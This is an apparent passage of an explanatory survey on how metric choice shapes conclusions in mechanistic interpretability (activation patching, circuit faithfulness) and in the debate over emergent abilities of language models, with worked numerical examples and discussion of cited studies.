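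Suppose the logit difference in the corrupted run is −3, three identical heads each add 2 to it, and "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. If a researcher patches the heads one after another, leaving earlier patches in place, the heads get the following credit.

| Metric | Head patched first | Head patched second | Head patched third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +2 | +2 | +2 |
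| Log-probability of "Mary" | +1.74 | +1.00 | +0.26 |
| Probability of "Mary" | +0.22 | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| Accuracy | 0 | +1 | 0 |

With accuracy as the metric, whichever head is patched second appears responsible for the whole effect, because that patch takes the logit difference past zero. If the researcher patched each head separately, as in most exploratory work, each patch would bring the logit difference only to −1, and accuracy would show no effect for any head.

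Their plot for GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" shows a real case. The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15. Its probability jumps at around layer 17 and is nearly flat after layer 18. The logit difference rises only modestly at around layer 17. The layer where the model appears to arrive at its answer is therefore different for each metric.

Adding effects in logits is still an approximation. *Forbidden Facts* tested it on Llama-2 chat models instructed not to give the right answer to a factual question. In the smallest model, patching 35 of 1,057 components together reproduced the full suppression. The components' separate effects on the log-odds summed to less than their joint effect, though the two were close for small sets of components, especially in the larger models. Backup heads cause a different error. Heimersheim and Nanda cite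 a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed, so patching would show only about 30% of its normal effect.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would hold if another part of the model changed. They tested this in GPT-2 small by changing an earlier head that steers a name mover away from one of the names, then measuring the name mover's effect with its own output held fixed. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The result supports adding the effects of these two heads, but Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

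### Large effects that flip few answers

A patch can also replace only part of a component's activation, its value along one direction, and leave the rest alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* does this with the name task and reports two scores. In these experiments a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name, so the continuous score is the fractional fall in logit difference:

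fall = 1 − LD_patched / LD_original

The discrete score is the share of predictions that flip to the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Average fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer-8 MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| All of the residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction there that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
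| The direction there that a search found | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The single MLP direction cuts the average logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7%, from 3.5 to about 1.9, but hardly ever changes the answer. The odds for the right name fall from about 33:1 to 6.5:1. The paper favours the continuous score because several components often contribute to one signal. Three components with effects of this size would together reverse the prediction, but a researcher who counted only changed answers would dismiss all three.

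An average drop in logit difference of more than 100% doesn't mean that most predictions flip. The direction that shifts attention lowers the logit difference by 111.5% on average but flips fewer than half the predictions, presumably because large effects on some sentences outweigh small ones on others.

However, the MLP direction is also the paper's main example of an illusion. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer, so the layer doesn't normally carry the signal. One part of the direction differs between the two sentences but has no influence on later layers, while the other part could influence them but normally stays constant. Patching along the direction switches on a pathway that the model was not using. The logit difference correctly measures a real effect of the patch, but that effect is poor evidence about how the model works without intervention.

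### What a logit difference can hide

The logit difference can rise either because the right answer gains or because the wrong one loses. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular danger when researchers patch clean activations into a corrupted run, where the model starts out confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5. The patch scores as half of a full recovery even though it destroyed the model's ability to answer. The probability of the right answer, "Mary", would not show this false recovery, since it would fall almost to zero.

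Several recent papers guard against this. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers alongside their logit difference, so a reader can tell which of them changed. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a flipped answer only if the two permitted answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

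Logit difference also ignores every token outside the comparison. This is useful when the question is how the model chooses between two names, because a head that makes all names more likely raises "Mary" and "John" equally and leaves the difference unchanged. But the patched model might prefer a third name, or no name at all, and the score wouldn't show it. When there are several wrong answers, researchers have to decide which to include. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, compares the right count with the average of the two most likely wrong ones. It also measures the gap in probability between the right count and the answer the model gives. Answers longer than one token require a further compromise. For example, *Beyond Patching* scores only the first token of multi-token country names.

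Accuracy is useful at the end of an investigation, once researchers have a proposed circuit, a set of components that they think performs the task. They can replace the activations of everything else and check whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda accept discrete metrics for this purpose because the circuit is supposed to explain the model's correct answers, and they expect all reasonable metrics to agree if the circuit is correct.

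Discrete scores are much less reliable for locating a behaviour or comparing models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reworded problems without changing their meaning and tested whether patching could recover the answers. Patching succeeded in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper describes as a stark divide between architectures. But a patch that brought Qwen most of the way back to the answer would score the same as one that had no effect. In a separate experiment on the model's components, interventions on Qwen's MLP layers did recover 29 of the 60.

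A discrete score can also suggest a sharp boundary between layers. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) measures how often a patch at each layer flips the answer, fits a single step to the curve, and calls the layer at the step the onset of the instruction. This fit returns a boundary whether the curve is gradual or abrupt. Even an abrupt rise in flips could come from a logit difference that grew steadily through the layers until it passed zero.

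### Comparing the whole output

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids choosing particular answers. It compares the probabilities of all tokens in the clean run with those in another run:

KL = Σᵢ p_clean(i) × log(p_clean(i) / p_other(i))

KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. A patch scores well if it brings the corrupted run's probabilities closer to the clean ones. In Zhang and Nanda's name task with swapped names, KL divergence detected both negative heads, as logit difference did, and they consider it a reasonable alternative to logit difference. But it responds to every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift from "the" to "a".

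GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, so patching each one separately is slow. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the metric in the clean run. This fails with KL divergence, which is at its minimum of 0 in the clean run, so its slope there is zero and every connection would appear to have no effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) avoided KL for this reason. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov solved the problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) by averaging the slope over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, and five blends were enough.

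The other problem is that rounding can make the KL divergence infinite. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a computer may round a tiny one to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this for Pythia-160M. Where its KL experiments worked, they led to the same broad conclusions as logit and probability differences.

### Components that lower performance

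Negative heads complicate the evaluation of whole circuits as well as the search for single heads. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they replace everything outside the circuit. The formula resembles the one for a single patch:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the metric, often a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0, the helpful heads together add 4, and the harmful ones subtract 1, so the full model reaches 3. A circuit with three quarters of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also reaches 3, so its faithfulness is 1 despite what it omits. A circuit with all the helpful heads and no harmful ones has a faithfulness of 1.33.

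*Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts and found an average faithfulness of 1.01. It explains that the score can exceed 1 when the neurons left out have a suppressive effect overall. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) called evaluating circuits with negative components an unsolved problem.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, responds by splitting faithfulness into two scores. Both use circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it rewards methods that find helpful components. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. If faithfulness were 1.33 at every size, the ratio would be an excellent 1.33, but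 the distance would be 0.33 instead of the ideal 0.

The choice between the two scores affects which methods look good. Hanna and colleagues' method did best on average on both, but a method that learns which connections it can remove while preserving the model's behaviour was competitive only on distance. Hanna and colleagues had faced the same choice when building circuits. They ranked connections by the absolute size of their effects, although keeping only the most helpful ones would have made the circuits perform better.

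Using many sizes also avoids another cut-off, the level of faithfulness a circuit must reach. Researchers often report the smallest circuit that reaches a given level, and the choice of level can change the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore reports the size at several levels from 85% upwards.

### Has the advice held?

Logit difference has become a common default. Mueller and colleagues use it to locate circuits in models of up to 8 billion parameters, based on Zhang and Nanda's experiments, which went up to 6 billion. Mueller and colleagues also write that "no choice of m [the metric] is perfect", and they count matching answers instead for most of their tests of whether a model represents a particular concept. Their benchmark's use of logit difference is not a new test of the metric, and 8 billion parameters is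 small by current standards.

Many researchers now also report a continuous and a discrete score together, as Heimersheim and Nanda advised. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures whether a patch makes the right option the top one, and how far that option's logit moves relative to the average option. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports a logit difference and the share of trials in which the first token changes. Some papers still use probability. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures the effect of patches by the probability of a forbidden word, and *Failure by Interference* (2025) uses changes in probability to find circuits for closing brackets, then evaluates those circuits with logits.

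Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size to see whether the one with higher faithfulness also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Four tasks used ordinary language models, and ten used small models with circuits known in advance. Among circuits that automated methods found on the four language-model tasks, the one with higher faithfulness agreed less often with the full model in 18.0% of pairs when faithfulness was measured with KL divergence, 17.6% with a difference of probabilities and 16.4% with logit difference. When they instead made circuits by editing known ones, across all fourteen tasks, the order reversed, with rates of 3.7% for KL divergence, 5.2% for the difference of probabilities and 6.1% for logit difference.

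Some disagreement is expected, because their standard for the better circuit is mostly a count of matching answers, and a tiny change in logits can flip an answer. Many of the losses were also small. Among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, the median loss was one percentage point when the replacement activations came from other prompts. Still, the results don't support ranking logit difference as the best metric in general. They also weaken Heimersheim and Nanda's suggestion that agreement among metrics is stronger evidence than any one metric alone. On the language-model tasks, all three metrics ranked the worse of two automatically found circuits above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%.

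The values researchers substituted for the missing activations mattered far more. With KL divergence and the same automatically found circuits, the error rate was 18.0% using activations from other prompts, 27.6% using averages and 41.2% using zeros. Geng and colleagues then took 100 pairs of circuits that KL had ranked wrongly and, without changing the metric, restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. KL then ranked 96 of the pairs correctly.

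## Did the choice of metric create the emergent abilities of language models?

Researchers who compare whole models face the same problem as those who patch a single one. Their best-known dispute is about emergent abilities, which small models appear to lack and larger models appear to have. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rules, rather than the models, could account for many of the jumps in performance.

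### The 2022 claim

In each of the examples, scores stay close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rise well above it. On the arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On MMLU, three families of models did no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters or fewer, and much better at 70 to 280 billion.

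The claim that language models have emergent abilities has two parts, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means nobody could have foreseen the change by extending the trend from smaller models. Either can occur without the other. A developer who knew that every new model gained 1 in log-odds could predict which model would suddenly start passing an exact-match test. A slow rise can still surprise people who did not know when it would begin.

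Results on a test called Word in Context show how hard emergent abilities are to predict. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had suggested. The dispute matters for safety because, as Wei and colleagues warned, risks could emerge in the same way.

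"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" does not claim that an ability always emerges at the same model size. PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 had not, though both were more than twice as large. Classifying tasks as emergent also involved judgement, since two authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and the paper acknowledges that "near-random" is a subjective standard.

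### How steady progress could look like a jump

The counter-argument has four premises:

1. As models grow, their loss per token falls smoothly. To illustrate this, Schaeffer and colleagues use loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. The probability of each right token, exp(−loss), therefore rises smoothly.
3. Benchmarks turn that probability into a score with a rule that is steep in places, such as exact match, or that has a step in it, such as multiple-choice accuracy.
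4. Test sets are often too small to register low success rates, and few large models exist, so charts lack the points that would show a gradual rise.

If these premises hold, a score can change sharply without any sharp change in the model. A researcher can check this by rescoring the same answers with a different metric. For written answers, Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance, the minimum number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. If we ignore additions and deletions, an answer of L tokens has an expected edit distance of L × (1 − p), where p is the probability that each token is correct. This distance falls linearly as p rises, whereas the probability of an exact match is p^L.

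The six invented models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size fit the power law with α at about −0.3. Their scores on a ten-token answer are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Exact match | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Expected edit distance | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

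From model 1 to model 3, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by 4.1, while exact match rises 8 percentage points. From model 3 to model 6, the number falls by only 1.9, while exact match rises 65 points. Edit distance doesn't improve in a straight line either, but most of its improvement comes before exact match has risen much.

The usual evidence for the premise about loss is the average loss over a large body of text. That average can hide abrupt changes, so the relevant measure is the loss on the task itself. Wei and colleagues had measured this in 2022 for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. On all six, the loss was already improving among models of up to 27 billion parameters, whose scores were still close to random. Both papers therefore accept that a score can hide progress.

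But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent at about the model size where the error rate started to fall. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei calls the transliteration of phonetic symbols the clearest case, with a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On a modified arithmetic task, he finds the loss only slightly smoother than the score.

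Wei and colleagues had also considered exact match as an explanation but judged it incomplete, because jumps appeared on multiple-choice tasks too. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice accuracy also jumps at a cut-off. That explains a jump on a single question, but it explains a jump in a benchmark's average only if many questions reach the cut-off at about the same model size.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

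Schaeffer and colleagues asked models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the right answer had four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump as the models grew, while edit distance on the same outputs improved steadily. Exact match fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance grew nearly in proportion to it, as the formulas predict.

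They then generated more test questions to check whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. Every model did better than chance, so the ability was not strictly absent from any of them. But chance is a very low bar here. Two four-digit numbers have 17,999 possible sums, so a model that got one sum in a thousand right would be about eighteen times as accurate as random guessing and still be useless for addition.

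Only four model sizes were available: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next, and the gap between them includes 13 billion, where Wei and colleagues had placed GPT-3's jump in three-digit arithmetic. Four points with a gap like that can't establish whether progress between them was smooth or sudden.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) raise further objections in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They see irregularities in the edit-distance curves and note that the claimed match between the data and the mathematical model comes without error bounds or a statistical test. They also argue that the charts for the larger test sets obscure a jump that is still there, because the vertical axis is logarithmic and a rise from 10% to 100% takes up no more room than one from 0.1% to 1%.

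The survey's example of a jump looks different on another scale. It cites accuracy on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last step is by far the largest in percentage points, but it also covers a much larger increase in model size.

| Step | Growth in size | Gain in accuracy | Gain in log-odds | Gain in log-odds per tenfold growth |
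|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 13 billion | 2.2 times | 7 points | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 13.5 times | 72 points | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Measured this way, the models improved faster before the supposed jump than during it. The same is true of accuracy per digit, which would be about 22%, 43% and 93% if we treat the answer as three independent digits. We can't tell from these calculations what happened between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but the three scores alone are poor evidence of a break.

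Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. If each digit is one token, an answer of 2,724 has an edit distance of 1 because one digit is wrong, although it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9,699 is off by only 25 but has an edit distance of 3.

This is a good reason not to use edit distance to measure arithmetic ability, but it does less to weaken the argument about jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues need only a measure that follows the probability of each correct token, even if it is a poor test of arithmetic. The more serious problem is that a model could learn the digit positions abruptly, one after another, and the total number of wrong digits would still fall in fairly even steps.

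### Five metrics out of 39

Other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas a jump produced by scoring should appear only under some. To find candidates, they used an emergence score that the creators of BIG-Bench had devised:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring models)

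The score is negative if the model with the lowest result is larger than the model with the highest. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence.

That count depends on a cut-off, which Berti and colleagues give as 100. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the changes are 5, 10 and 70, so the median squared change is 100. Dividing the range by the square root of that median gives an emergence score of 85/10, or 8.5. An even rise over four models would score 3. The series falls far below the cut-off even though the last model gains 70 points.

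The formula can also wrongly give a high score to a small rise. Results of 5%, 5.01%, 5.02% and 7% have a range of 2 points and a typical change of 0.01 points, so they score 200. This two-point rise would pass the cut-off that a 70-point jump fails, because the score depends mainly on how flat the results are before the rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the score only suggests emergence, and checked it against tasks that Wei had labelled by hand. Under those labels, emergent abilities appeared with 4 of the 39 metrics, a similar count. Two of those four, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities.

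The 92% covers only the BIG-Bench part of the list. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 prompting or training techniques that help only large models. If 62 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks used one of the two metrics, the share would be 92.5%. MMLU is all multiple-choice, so adding its subjects gives 113 of the 125 tasks, or 90%. The tasks are therefore concentrated in these two metrics, but the figure doesn't cover the 12 techniques.

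The concentration of jumps under those two metrics is harder to interpret. If nearly all BIG-Bench tasks used them, nearly all the jumps would occur under them whatever the cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't give the share of tasks that did alongside the 92%. At least eight of the 39 metrics also measure bias, stereotypes or fairness, so the absence of jumps under those is barely relevant to whether abilities emerge. Rescoring the same answers with a different metric is better evidence than counting metrics, because it keeps the task and the model fixed.

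The list strongly supports the premise about sparse model sizes. Of its 51 MMLU subjects, 44 became emergent with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The next smaller version had 7 billion parameters, so nearly a third of the list's 137 entries depend on one tenfold gap between two models. Any steady improvement within that gap would look like a jump.

Some of the others could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000. Someone who searches even 88,000 noisy curves for sudden rises will probably find a few.

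### LaMDA and the Brier score

Google had made LaMDA's BIG-Bench outputs available, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore multiple-choice tasks directly. When they used the Brier score instead of accuracy on tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test, and add that a task on Swahili and English proverbs was not emergent under the original metric either.

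There is also a question of what had been improving. A Brier score or a loss can get better without the model becoming any better at telling right from wrong. Suppose a small model answers two-option questions at random but always gives its choice a probability of 99%, while a larger one gives both options 50%. Neither knows anything, and their scores are:

| | Small, overconfident model | Larger, undecided model |
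|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Average Brier score | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Both continuous metrics show a large improvement, and here it is accuracy that correctly shows none.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2022 analysis of three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at a certain size, and accuracy rose substantially from there. The gap between them is the same kind of quantity as the logit difference in activation patching. The early rise in both averages suggests that some of the smooth progress came from lower confidence instead of growing knowledge, although one of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.

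Partial credit is another way to look for smooth progress in written answers. For three BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted every metric the benchmark offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference answer. The scores jumped under all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics themselves. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences and takes a root, so the score is zero if any share is zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

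This reply answers the argument based on BLEU and ROUGE, and it shows that a metric that gives partial credit isn't necessarily smooth. It does not explain the kink in the loss on transliteration. A steep scoring rule also cannot account for the sharp transitions that more recent work has found in continuous metrics.

### Jumps made on purpose

If metrics can create jumps, it should be possible to produce one where nobody had seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with three kinds of image network. The simplest is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. The researchers then instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cut-off, and at some cut-offs the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

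The other two kinds of network were scored on groups of images, and a group counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly. One network classified handwritten digits and the other classified characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single images improved gradually as the networks grew, but the share of correct groups stayed low and then climbed steeply, as exact-match scores do on long answers. Testing fewer network sizes made the rise look even sharper.

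These experiments prove that a scoring rule alone can produce the pattern that Wei and colleagues described. They can't show that the scoring rule caused the pattern in language models, since a real change in ability could produce the same curve. Evidence about the cause has to come from the GPT-3 and LaMDA tests.

### Is exact match the score that matters?

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but he doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks partial credit is unhelpful here and that any way of assigning it would be arbitrary. On this view, exact match is the natural score, and the improvement in log-probability is interesting mainly if it helps predict when exact match will rise. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it helped with this prediction.

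Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many practical tasks are like the hurdle because they require a long series of steps to go right. Often nobody knows how to divide such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, so there may be no obvious equivalent of jump height to measure.

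The objection is strongest for tasks where a partly right answer has no value, such as writing a program to open a lock. It is weaker for essays or translations, where users benefit from partial improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds.

In an online discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, a commenter similarly objected that they had picked edit distance after seeing the jumps, whereas benchmark designers had picked accuracy before they knew how scores would change with model size. The commenter's concern was that, with enough freedom to choose a metric, one can straighten almost any curve in hindsight. Another commenter replied that partial credit and Brier scores are ordinary ways to grade answers, and suggested checking whether the metrics fit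 only old data by testing whether future models also improve smoothly under them.

Some patterns are harder to attribute to a steep metric. Wei cites tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes before it improves. Stretching or compressing a metric's scale doesn't change which of two models scores higher, so it can't turn a decline into steady progress. A different metric might rank the models differently, but someone would have to show that it does. Wei also cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This prompting lowers small models' scores and raises those of large ones.

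### What a smooth curve can settle

Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious in the published paper than its reputation suggests. They state that they do not claim large language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. They also allow that some abilities may appear abruptly while others seem to jump because of the metric. A caption in their May 2023 preprint stated more strongly that "emergent abilities are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the final version, they wrote instead that the choice of metrics can explain the observation, but they kept the stronger wording in the caption's heading.

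Their evidence supports the cautious claim that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy does not establish an abrupt change in the model. Anyone who claims such a change should check a continuous score, a larger test set and more model sizes. Zhao also suggests testing harder and easier subsets of the questions, trying different prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the score does. But smooth curves on two arithmetic tasks and a few multiple-choice ones do not rule out abrupt changes on other tasks, and a jump in exact match can still matter to someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

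Some researchers think emergence shouldn't be judged by the shape of the performance curve. Berti and colleagues describe a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell to call an ability emergent only if researchers can identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains it. By that definition, an ability could emerge gradually, and a sudden rise in a score would not be enough to show emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that the debate over metrics misses the point, because abilities arise from the joint behaviour of many simple components. Both uses of the word are legitimate, but they don't answer the safety question of whether a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

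Schaeffer's public comments went well beyond what the experiments showed. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That would require someone to be measuring the right continuous quantity beforehand and to know what value of it corresponds to success. The arithmetic tests met both conditions, because the right answers were known and a perfect edit distance is zero. An ability that nobody has thought to test has no curve to extend and no known point at which it becomes dangerous.

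## Which jumps remain when the metric is changed?

Researchers have tried continuous metrics on exams, long addition, memorised facts and simple text completion, and some of the jumps in reported abilities remained. This suggests that scoring rules alone did not cause those jumps. But a continuous metric can also have a flat stretch, so each case needs checking.

### Exams that stay at chance

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports the largest of these experiments. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pre-training loss, the average loss on that text, because a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores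 stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all rose above chance at about the same loss, so the bend is less likely to be a fluke of one run. But all the evidence for it comes from those three long runs. The other 28 models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens each and never rose above chance on the four benchmarks. After the bend, scores climbed gradually, so the experiment shows where improvement starts, not a sudden jump from failure to success. A curve that rises very slowly at first and then steepens could look much like this bend.

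On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Both the probability and accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell below the same level, then rose. They scored GSM8K only by exact match, so a steep metric could still explain the bend there.

### Does the probability have its own floor?

The average probability of the right option does have a baseline at chance. Suppose a model ignores the question and gives each of the four letters a fixed probability. Each letter is right about a quarter of the time on both exams, so the right option gets an average probability of about 0.25, even if the model strongly favors one letter.

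This resting point hides much less than the floor of exact match does. Exact match is almost flat near zero, but the probability of the right option is fairly steep at 0.25. If the right option's logit exceeds each of the other three by d, its share of their total probability is

p = exp(d) / (exp(d) + 3)

| Lead of the right option, d | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

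MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the margin of error near chance is at most about 0.7 percentage points, and even a lead of 0.1 on every question would be detectable. The shape of the metric is therefore a poor explanation for the flat stretch.

The answer format is a better candidate explanation. A model might find "via protein transporters called GLUT4" more plausible than the wrong answers without being able to match it to the letter A. Its probability for the right letter would then stay at 0.25 while its knowledge grew. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes MMLU's jumps to this format. However, Du and colleagues found that their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, and they suspect that MMLU is simply harder. Scoring the full text of each option as well as its letter would help separate the two explanations.

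### Why the Brier score moved earlier

Unlike the other two metrics, the Brier score also improved before the loss reached 2.2. Lower confidence alone can improve a Brier score, and expanding its formula shows by how much:

average Brier score = 1 − 2 × (average probability of the right option) + (average of Σ pᵢ²)

The last term measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0.25 when the model spreads it evenly. For a model that ignores the questions, the middle term is fixed at 0.5, so spreading probability evenly can lower the score from 1.5 to 0.75.

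Du and colleagues therefore dismiss any improvement that leaves the score above 0.75. That is too strict as a general rule. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1 − 0.8 + 1 = 1.2, which is worse than 0.75, even though it picks the right option more often than chance. In their experiment, the stronger evidence that the models had not yet learned to answer is that the probability of the right option stayed flat.

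Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for LaMDA. If those scores were averaged over the options, only the largest model did better than uniform guessing, and the improvement at smaller sizes could have come from falling overconfidence. This reading is plausible but not established, because Du and colleagues inferred the averaging from how low the scores were.

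### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Developers usually train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from chance. A number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with 200 seeds per size on addition and 250 per size on counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

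At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. On the counting task, performance jumped suddenly with model size for one seed and rose in a nearly straight line for another. Runs at different model sizes aren't related just because they share a seed, so each of these curves is a series of unrelated draws.

Averaging over seeds conceals the two groups. If a share π of runs succeeds, the average score is

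average = π × (score of successful runs) + (1 − π) × (score of failed runs)

In this invented example, successful runs always score 90% and failed runs 5%:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 10% | 26% | 42% | 58% | 74% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 14% | 27% | 41% | 54% | 68% | 82% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

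The average score climbs in a straight line, although no run scores 41% or 54%. A developer who trained one model per size would have a 44% chance of seeing a single clean jump and a 55% chance of seeing at least one model do worse than the next smaller one.

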